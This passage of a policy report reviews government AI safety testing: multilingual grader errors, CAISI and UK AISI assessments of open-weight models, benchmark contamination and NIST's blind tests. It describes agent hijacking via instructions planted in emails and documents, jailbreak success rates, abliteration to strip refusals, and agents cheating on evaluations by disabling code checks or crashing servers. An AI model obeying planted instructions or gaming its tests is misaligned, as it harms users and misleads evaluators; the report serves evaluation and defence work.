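Some Telugu answers were so garbled or irrelevant that the grader marked them harmless. A developer who only translates an English test could therefore get a reassuring safety score for a model that works poorly in the new language.

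### When the automatic grader is wrong

In the multilingual exercise, a language model and people graded the same answers. Their grades differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi and no more than 5% in Kiswahili. The amount of text available in a language therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an automatic grader will do.

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The grader often passed these answers because of the warning. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that came after an explanation, a common order in a language whose speakers may find a blunt "no" impolite.

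Japan's figures show how much this can distort a result. People judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, but the grader caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never failed an answer that people had accepted. Without human readers, the testers would have reported failure rates of about 10% and 3% instead of about 20% and 8%.

A small developer can correct for this by having people read a sample of the answers the grader passed and a sample of those it failed. Let *q* be the share of all answers that the grader fails. Let *f* be the share of those that people also fail, and *m* the share of the grader's passes that people fail. Then:

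true failure rate = *qf* + (1 − *q*)*m*

Suppose a company in Nairobi tests a Kiswahili chatbot on 2,000 prompts and the grader fails 200 answers, or 10%. Kiswahili speakers then read 100 of the failed answers and 200 of the 1,800 that passed, chosen at random. They agree that 80 of the 100 are bad and find 20 bad answers among the 200. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 21%. Reading all 300 answers at a minute each takes five hours, which even a very small company could manage before a major release.

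Reviewers shouldn't see the grader's verdict before making their own judgement. In the multilingual exercise they could see it, and Japan's team recommended hiding it. For the agent exercise, the organisers kept the verdicts off the main grading sheet. A second reviewer also helps, because Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply with each other and changed their own minds.

The prompts from the multilingual exercise are available for free in Moonshot's public repository. The Nairobi company could start with the Kiswahili ones and add questions about its own product.

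### Agents in nine languages

The fraud and data-leak tests gave each agent 156 tasks per language. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained malicious instructions. The rest were harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets that included a password. To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful tasks and handle the harmless ones safely.

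*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. No language was consistently safer. The larger model passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, while the smaller one passed 24% in English and 35% in French.

Canada's institute found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because they couldn't use the translated tools. This explains some of the better safety results in Farsi. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A developer serving Farsi speakers should rerun its safety tests after every upgrade, even if the old model did well.

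The Canadian team also tried using a small filter model, Granite Guardian, as protection. It flagged as harmful all of the Farsi prompts about fraud and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. A developer should also check that it lets ordinary requests through.

Automatic graders did worse on agents than they had on chatbots. They disagreed with people on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The highest rates were in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, with Kiswahili averaging about 40%. The models and tasks were different, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 5%. But the Nairobi company would need to check its grader again if its chatbot began to move money.

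In the hacking tests, institutes varied the settings to see which ones mattered. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt brought almost no extra successes, so developers who pay by the token could save money by using the smaller budget. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score by 39% on one set of tasks but barely affected the other model. Because the effect can differ this much between models, it is better for developers to try a few temperatures than to copy one from someone else's test.

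The testers also found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task told the agent to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py". Four attempts out of ten failed as a result, and a company that looked only at the score would have blamed the model for them.

### What could the newer institutes do afterwards?

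Governments presented these exercises partly as training. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* says the multilingual exercise was meant "to build up evaluation capabilities". The work that four newer or smaller institutes took on gives some idea of whether it succeeded.

| Institute | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise and later |
|---|---|---|
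| Kenya | Graded Kiswahili answers | Wrote ten fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking tests |
| Korea | Graded Korean answers | Tested the effects of model size and temperature, then ran a separate test with Singapore |
| Japan | Supplied translations, and ran and graded Japanese tests | Translated and graded Japanese tasks, and checked the English grades |
| Australia | Ran and graded Mandarin tests | Ran hacking tests alongside the UK and EU |

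Kenya's staff progressed from grading answers to other people's prompts to writing their own tests, with the simulated tools an agent would need. Their tasks mentioned Safaricom, a Kenyan telecoms company, and its mobile-money service M-Pesa. Singapore's team replaced these names with Indian equivalents for the Hindi version, so another country could use the Kenyan work.

Korea later designed a more realistic test with Singapore. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that, across 12 customer service and office tasks, agents sometimes completed the job correctly but still mishandled private data.

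The table shows what the institutes did, but not whether they could have done it without the joint tests. Nobody measured their skills before and after. Australia relied partly on Data61, an arm of its national science agency, which presumably had much of the expertise already. Kenya's recorded work was in writing, grading and analysis, and Singapore still ran its fraud tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' list of attendees at the network's July 2025 meeting includes the US but not Kenya.

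The most reusable product of this work is test material. For example, Japan's team translated AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set of potentially problematic questions, into ten languages. A model developer could use the set to find weak refusals, but the multilingual exercise included only 48 of its questions, too few to compare two good models reliably.

### Who gets the training?

The network arguably trains governments more than developers. The institutes chose the models, did most of the grading and discussed the results among themselves. They also withheld information developers would want. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but don't say which did worse, so a company choosing between them for a Malay chatbot learns little.

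The network's written advice has a similar limitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first best-practice document, is for outside evaluators and recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which is what the Nairobi company needs. But it doesn't cover how to build a new test, interpret the results, red-team a system or evaluate an agent in depth. The small bank with the customer-service assistant would need help with most of these. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

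Developers are more likely to approach an institute in their own country. A company in Nairobi would probably get more useful advice from people who speak Kiswahili and know how M-Pesa fraud works than from an office in London. Local institutes can also spread skills through the organisations they work with. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits Data61, Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs with technical help on the agent exercise. Those groups can use what they learned when they work for companies.

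Some of the newer advice for evaluators also suits small developers. France's institute recommends that testers with little time or money first identify the decision the result will inform and what result would change it. It suggests they then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. For the bank, that might mean trying 20 questions on a new model before paying for all 200.

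This reply is convincing about what local institutes could do, but there is little evidence that companies have asked them for help. The exercise reports recommend that developers train and test their models in more languages, but don't describe any developer doing so. The exercises also didn't give companies a way to bring in their own products, unlike Singapore's domestic sandbox.

Standards may eventually reach more developers than the institutes can. The Korea Times (2026) reported that in June 2026, standards bodies from Korea, Singapore, the UK, Australia and Canada agreed to work together on testing methods and other groundwork for international rules. If that work leads to a standard for multilingual testing, a bank in Seoul could write it into a supplier's contract. The supplier would then have to check its automatic grader in Korean, even if it had never heard of the network.

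## Can a government evaluation replace an open-weight developer's own tests?

A government evaluation can't replace a developer's own tests, mainly because the results usually arrive after people have already downloaded the model. Since September 2025, CAISI and UK AISI have published tests of several Chinese open-weight models, sometimes covering dangers the developer had not reported on. Only the results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out before the planned release of the weights, and just four days before.

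### CAISI's tests from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

| Model | Results published | Capability | Agent hijacking | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Far easier to hijack than US frontier models | Best model answered 94% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US ones | No published result | No published result |
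| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | No published result | No published result |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Probably the best open-weight model at its release | Resisted every public attack | Refused most openly malicious requests, but helped to build exploits |

In the DeepSeek study, CAISI compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found the largest gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey the hidden instructions. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran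 malware and gave away users' login details. When CAISI added a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests, R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation of the model five weeks later. CAISI called Kimi a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, although Kimi scored 50.5% on one of the two hacking tests and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Both scored 40% on the other test, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also measured censorship and counted downloads, but it reported nothing about hijacking or misuse. A bank choosing a model for a customer-service agent that December could have learned how easily attackers hijacked agents that used DeepSeek's models, but it would have had no such information about Kimi.

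In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%.

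To compare models overall, CAISI used a formula like the one in AI 800-3 to estimate each model's ability. V4 Pro's ability came out at 800 points, Opus 4.6's at 999 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. If the gap between two models is *D* points, the stronger one's odds of completing a task are higher by a factor of:

10^(*D*/400)

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead therefore multiplies its odds of success by about 14 compared with V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of completing, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also compared the two companies' prices, but again published nothing on hijacking or misuse.

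CAISI returned to both subjects in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and used UK AISI's Inspect for the agent tests. For the hijacking test, it gave the model a simulated workspace and planted attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 published attacks on practice cases, picked the best for each situation and used those on fresh cases. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept trying new attacks, which GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

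GLM-5.2's resistance to misuse depended on how the tester asked. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a way to take advantage of a software flaw. Those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and a real attacker could leave it out too. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded how detailed those answers were but not whether they were correct.

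Z.ai had reported no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. The company may have tested these privately, but its customers would have had no official figures without CAISI. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later, so customers waited 31 days for those figures.

### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, each attempted five times. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier.

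The upper figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps to steal the data, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The results also don't show whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep track of a long job.

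Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably get less far.

UK AISI presents the gap as time for defenders to prepare before criminals can get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The institute's estimate covers only hacking, and the institute warns that the estimate doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and gives a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

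This is useful to a hospital deciding how quickly to fix its software, but less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a particular model, because the developer first needs to know what that model can do.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

In July 2026 the British and American institutes came close to providing this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 on hosted servers and plans to publish the weights by 27 July |
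| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish joint preliminary findings |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights |
| Later | Moonshot publishes the weights and a technical report |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on the simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how often.

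The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

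Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That was arguably the most urgent finding for Moonshot, which still controlled every copy of the model and could have strengthened its refusals before publishing the weights.

But four days is very little time to retrain a model's refusals, check that it still answers ordinary questions and test it again, so Moonshot would almost certainly have had to postpone the release to do all this. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published the weights under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute them. A search found no public response from the company to the findings before the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings led to any changes.

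A developer could find the scores reassuring, because Kimi K3 was far behind the closed models, or worrying, because it was better at hacking than any open-weight model available in June and publishing it would give attackers something new. The policy that DeepSeek adopted in December would put a model with these results in the middle tier, and an ethics committee would have to approve its release. Moonshot was not bound by any such policy in July.

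The tests also had limits that both institutes acknowledged. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once the weights were available for anyone to download.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A safeguard score means less for an open-weight model because an attacker can remove the model's refusals instead of using prompts to get around them. A common method, called abliteration, finds and removes the pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with refusing. The altered model keeps most of its knowledge but seldom refuses.

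CAISI acknowledges this in its report on GLM-5.2, calling its safeguard results a "lower bound" because they measure misuse through prompts alone. Suppose a new model answers 3 of CAISI's 30 malicious requests, or 10%. Someone using an unaltered copy could get roughly that rate, but someone who removes the refusals might get answers to all 30, limited only by the model's knowledge of hacking.

CAISI did not test altered versions of the models in that report. Its capability scores are therefore a better guide to the worst case than its safeguard scores, but they could still be too low if a determined attacker trained the model further. UK AISI also says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, the institute only retried them a few times.

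In its safeguard tests, CAISI left on the filters that American companies run around their closed models, but added none to GLM-5.2. This setup matches what a user would get from each product, but it doesn't show which company better trained its model to refuse, because the American scores reflect both the training and the filters.

Safeguard scores are still useful to an honest company that runs an unaltered copy. If the small bank used GLM-5.2 for its customer-service assistant, customers could type anything but couldn't change the weights, so the model's resistance to jailbreaks would matter a good deal.

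The assistant's resistance to hijacking would matter even more if it could read emails or make payments. Hijacking harms the person running the agent, so they have no reason to remove the protection. But the bank might accidentally weaken that protection by training the model further on its own data, so it should repeat the hijacking test afterwards.

### What only the developer can do

A developer can test a model while it is still in training. If an early version helps to build exploits, the company can read the conversations where it did so, write better training examples and check whether the next version improves. Government institutes mostly see the finished model. Their published scores can reveal a problem, such as GLM-5.2's failure to refuse any of the ten exploit tasks, but the company still has to find the cause and fix it.

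Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, so only the developer can decide not to. The developer can also release a smaller model, keep the strongest one on its own servers, or wait.

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would hold them back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety reasons for such a delay.

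This is unusually clear evidence that a developer changed a release because of the dangers it saw in its model. Z.ai had published no hacking test results for GLM-5.2, but it ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 itself. CAISI's report on the earlier model may have encouraged Z.ai to run the test, although ExploitBench was already well known and public.

The delay doesn't seem to have made the downloaded model very safe. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that its own closed models are safer, but others can download GLM-5.3 and check the results.

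Part of the explanation may be that some of the safeguards were separate from the model. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave those systems out.

A developer may test the wrong version of its model, choose easy tests or publish despite the results. But it can act on what it finds before it releases the weights, whereas CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out.

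### What governments add

Government tests give customers a result that the seller didn't produce. This matters because a developer can mislead customers without inventing results. DeepSeek could make V4 Pro look six months more advanced than CAISI found it to be just by reporting benchmarks on which the model did well.

CAISI says it chose its own benchmarks before seeing the results. To check that it had set the model up properly, it also repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result. It made a similar check for GLM-5.2, and used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. An evaluator who wanted to make the model look bad could have left that prompt out, and the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

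An institute can also compare many models under the same conditions. CAISI gave the models in its V4 Pro study the same budgets and agent software, which avoided the kind of mismatched settings that distorted scores in the international network's pilot.

A government may be the only tester that can properly compare a model's hacking ability with that of the best closed models. The public versions of closed models have filters that block many hacking requests. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with these filters off, and a Chinese competitor is very unlikely to get that access. DeepSeek's release policy depends on such comparisons. If the company tests only the public versions, it may underestimate the closed models and wrongly conclude that its own model has caught up. It could use CAISI's published scores instead, as long as CAISI keeps publishing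 them.

That is uncertain because officials reportedly gave an order to stop in June, although the GLM-5.3 assessment appeared three months later. Other institutes can do some of the same work once the weights are public. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

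Governments can also use sensitive expertise that developers struggle to hire. CAISI built some of its private tests with universities and other federal agencies, and it keeps its sensitive biology questions private.

This helps only the developers whose models the institutes choose to test. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they might be the best open-weight models at hacking. The Allen Institute's OLMo would be a poor candidate on that basis, so a small model developer should expect to do its own testing.

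### Is CAISI impartial?

CAISI has an official interest in the competition it is measuring. It is assigned to assess "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition in AI, among other work, and the White House directed it in the AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

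A sceptical reader could object to several choices in that report. In its announcement, CAISI says DeepSeek's models cost more to use, but its figure covers only one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance. The headline hijacking figure compares DeepSeek with American frontier models, while someone considering free weights may want a comparison with other open-weight models. The study included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the headline figure is a single average, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek compared with that model. Outsiders also can't repeat the private tests. The announcement lists adoption as another area where DeepSeek lagged, although adoption has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

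Most of these objections have reasonable answers. A test has to stay private to keep its questions out of training data. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle customers' emails needs to know how it compares with the best alternatives, including closed ones. CAISI also explained its cost comparison more fully in the V4 Pro study. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It reported that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare.

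CAISI has published other results that don't suit Lutnick's message, including that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack in its tests. CAISI and UK AISI also both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though UK AISI used its own set of short tasks. The two institutes work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from, say, a Chinese laboratory, but it makes it less likely that CAISI's test was slanted.

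The numbers are therefore probably sound, and the bias is more likely in what CAISI chooses to test and how officials describe the results. A bank comparing models would do well to read the tables and ignore the quotations in the press release.

Moonshot may find that harder. Around the time of the joint findings, Michael Kratsios accused the company of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of using restricted American chips. Kratsios is the White House science adviser, and Lutnick had invited him to help manage CAISI. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's weak hacking scores fitted the accusation about Fable, because Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of those outputs. The scores would fit equally well if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking than into other skills. Either way, a company that believes the tests are part of a case against it has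 a reason to dismiss even an accurate warning about its safeguards.

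## Can tests that anyone can read still be trusted?

A good score on a public test deserves less trust than a bad one, which is usually believable. Small developers rely on public tests, such as those in the UK's Inspect Evals library. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can adjust their models to suit it. A government can avoid much of this by keeping its tests secret, but then small developers can't run them.

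The harm depends on what the test measures. If a model has already seen the answers to a hacking test, it looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may be too cautious. If it has learned to refuse the 100 harmful requests on a public list, it looks safer than it is, and the developer may release it without fixing anything.

Even the people who make public safety tests seem to rely on them very little. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), they said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They also lacked feedback on whether anyone used theirs as intended. One worried that such tests could give developers a false sense of safety.

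### Contamination, tuning and exploitation

Contamination means that test material has got into the training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which offers a checklist for benchmark designers, considers it likely even when developers act in good faith. It can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model whose training data included three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for a version trained only on clean data. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly because, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out, most frontier developers don't release their training data.

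Sometimes a model's own output is evidence that it was trained on a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open-weight base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant, a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and in one case copied a typing error. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a popular programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a maths test.

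When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those problems anyway. DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points, and none of the four reproduced any complete item from MATH-500, another public test. Publishing a test therefore doesn't always make it unreliable for every model. But a small company that builds on ERNIE may inherit inflated scores even if it never trained on a test itself.

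Tuning a model to a test can inflate its score even if the model was never trained on the questions. For example, a small developer might try 30 training recipes and keep the one that scores best on a public maths test. It has then tuned its model to that test, perhaps without meaning to. One sign of tuning is a drop in the score when someone changes the tasks slightly.

This can happen even with original material, as the programming test DeepSWE shows. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, which Epoch AI says limits contamination. Another test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code in 89 of those tasks. *Benchleaking* reports runs in which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

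Exploitation happens during the test, when an agent finds the answer or gets the points without doing the task. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of help from a web search. The results may reveal which benchmark the question comes from, contain the passage the question is based on, or give the answer. NIST's *Background* cites the testing company Scale AI, which found that blocking access to Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the tests, lowered models' performance by about 15%. Agents can exploit a test this way even if it came out after the model's training ended.

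### What CAISI found in its old logs

In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its past agent tests for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases. CAISI counted an action as cheating if the agent exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how it worked in practice, even if the agent broke no explicit rule. The rates in the table are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases.

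| Test | What the agents did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found solutions on the internet | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software | Looked up a later version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that it would pass | 0.2% |
| CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, a test of known security flaws | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

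These successes were mostly too rare to change a model's overall score much, though CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were far more common. The highest rate came from a test that CAISI doesn't publish, which combines public and private tasks. Keeping tasks private can stop an agent from looking up a solution, but it doesn't fix a scoring program that gives full marks for a crashed server.

Developers can copy most of the remedies in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to let agents in hacking tests install software but visit only approved sites. It also rewrote unclear rules and made the models that review its logs more reliable by giving them the intended solution. Developers can also add scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about. Those using Inspect can restrict internet access in a similar way.

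The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the smaller AI developer Poolside, says that models could exploit all four of the public agent tests Poolside used, by reading leftover code history or searching the web for solutions. Poolside removed the history and offered its fixes to the tests' maintainers. It also reviewed its own runs with an automatic judge and human readers, and found no significant cheating. This is good evidence that a developer outside the leading labs took care over public tests, and Poolside could repair them only because they were public. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) also found exploitable flaws in popular agent benchmarks.

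### A gap between public and held-out scores

Suppose a model scores 82% on 500 public questions and 74% on 500 held-out ones, which the developer has never seen. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 13 points. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about once in 500 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely cause.

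The gap points to contamination or tuning only if the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to establish. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that differences in difficulty can explain part of a gap, and that a substantial gap can remain even when the two sets have passed formal matching checks. For example, in an experiment in *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions and then gave it 100 fresh ones. It scored 100% on the public questions and 74% on the fresh ones. But a model that hadn't memorised anything also did worse on the fresh questions, scoring 53% compared with 62.5% on the public ones. Only about 16 points of the first model's 26-point gap therefore came from memorisation.

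The developer can make the same comparison with an older model whose training ended before the public questions came out. Suppose that model scores 70% on the public set and 65% on the held-out set. Its 5-point gap can't come from contamination, which leaves only 3 points of the newer model's 8-point gap to explain. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of that 3-point difference is about 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the older model had done equally well on both sets, contamination or tuning would be the most likely explanation for the newer model's gap, though the developer couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

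Test designers can also write all the questions together and divide them at random into public and private sets. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe a test of how well agents use software tools, with 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. All but one of the 20 models did better on the public half, and the gaps ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. Contamination could explain this, but so could a public half that happened to be slightly easier, since all 20 models faced the same two halves. A shared difference in difficulty explains less well why the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for the open-weight models. Bandi and colleagues treat such gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination.

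A safety product can score well on a public test and much worse on new prompts, and the cause may not matter much to a buyer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters meant to block harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on 1,300 public prompts, with a score of 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts hid the harmful purpose in a plausible context, so they were probably harder as well as unfamiliar. In *GuardNet* (2026), another filter had a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data but caught none of the harmful prompts in a new set. The small bank with the customer-service assistant could be badly disappointed if it chose a filter by its public score.

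### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests volunteers' models on blind data, which neither the developers nor the public can see. The first three tests require a model to interpret images, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

| Subject | The model's task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | Estimate the probability that a chart shows one dot, two dots or none | 641 | Mean squared error |
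| Human genomes | Judge whether all the genetic variants in a list are correct | 10,000 | False alarms and misses, weighted equally |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | False alarms and misses, weighted by cost |

To take part, a developer sends NIST a request and accepts the evaluation plan and a participation agreement. Any model that meets the criteria and works with NIST's programming interface is eligible, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST promises to protect submitted models as sensitive government information. It tests them in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, then publishes each score with its margin of error and the developer's name. Developers can't keep a bad score private, which may deter some of the small developers who would learn most from the tests.

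Organisations can also supply data. If the bank had kept its 200 overdraft questions private, it could offer them to NIST and learn how leading models handled them without running the tests itself. It would probably have to wait, though, because NIST (2026) is accepting a "very limited number" of tests and models in the current first phase. NIST eventually hopes to host hundreds of tests.

The programme had barely started by mid-August, when NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only an unnamed "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genome test was 0.56. If this is a simple average of the false-alarm and miss rates, random guessing would score 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than that. NIST warns against expecting these scores to carry over to other tasks. A small developer would learn whether its model can read a quantum-dot chart, but not whether it refuses harmful requests.

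None of the tests covers dangerous capabilities. NIST doesn't say why, but the most likely reason is that this work is assigned elsewhere. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, while CAISI is responsible for NIST's unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks. A June 2026 order also created a separate classified process for cyber abilities. The public leaderboard is another obstacle, because ranking named models by how well they answer questions about making pathogens would help people who want to make a pathogen choose a model.

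### The UK's private cyber tests

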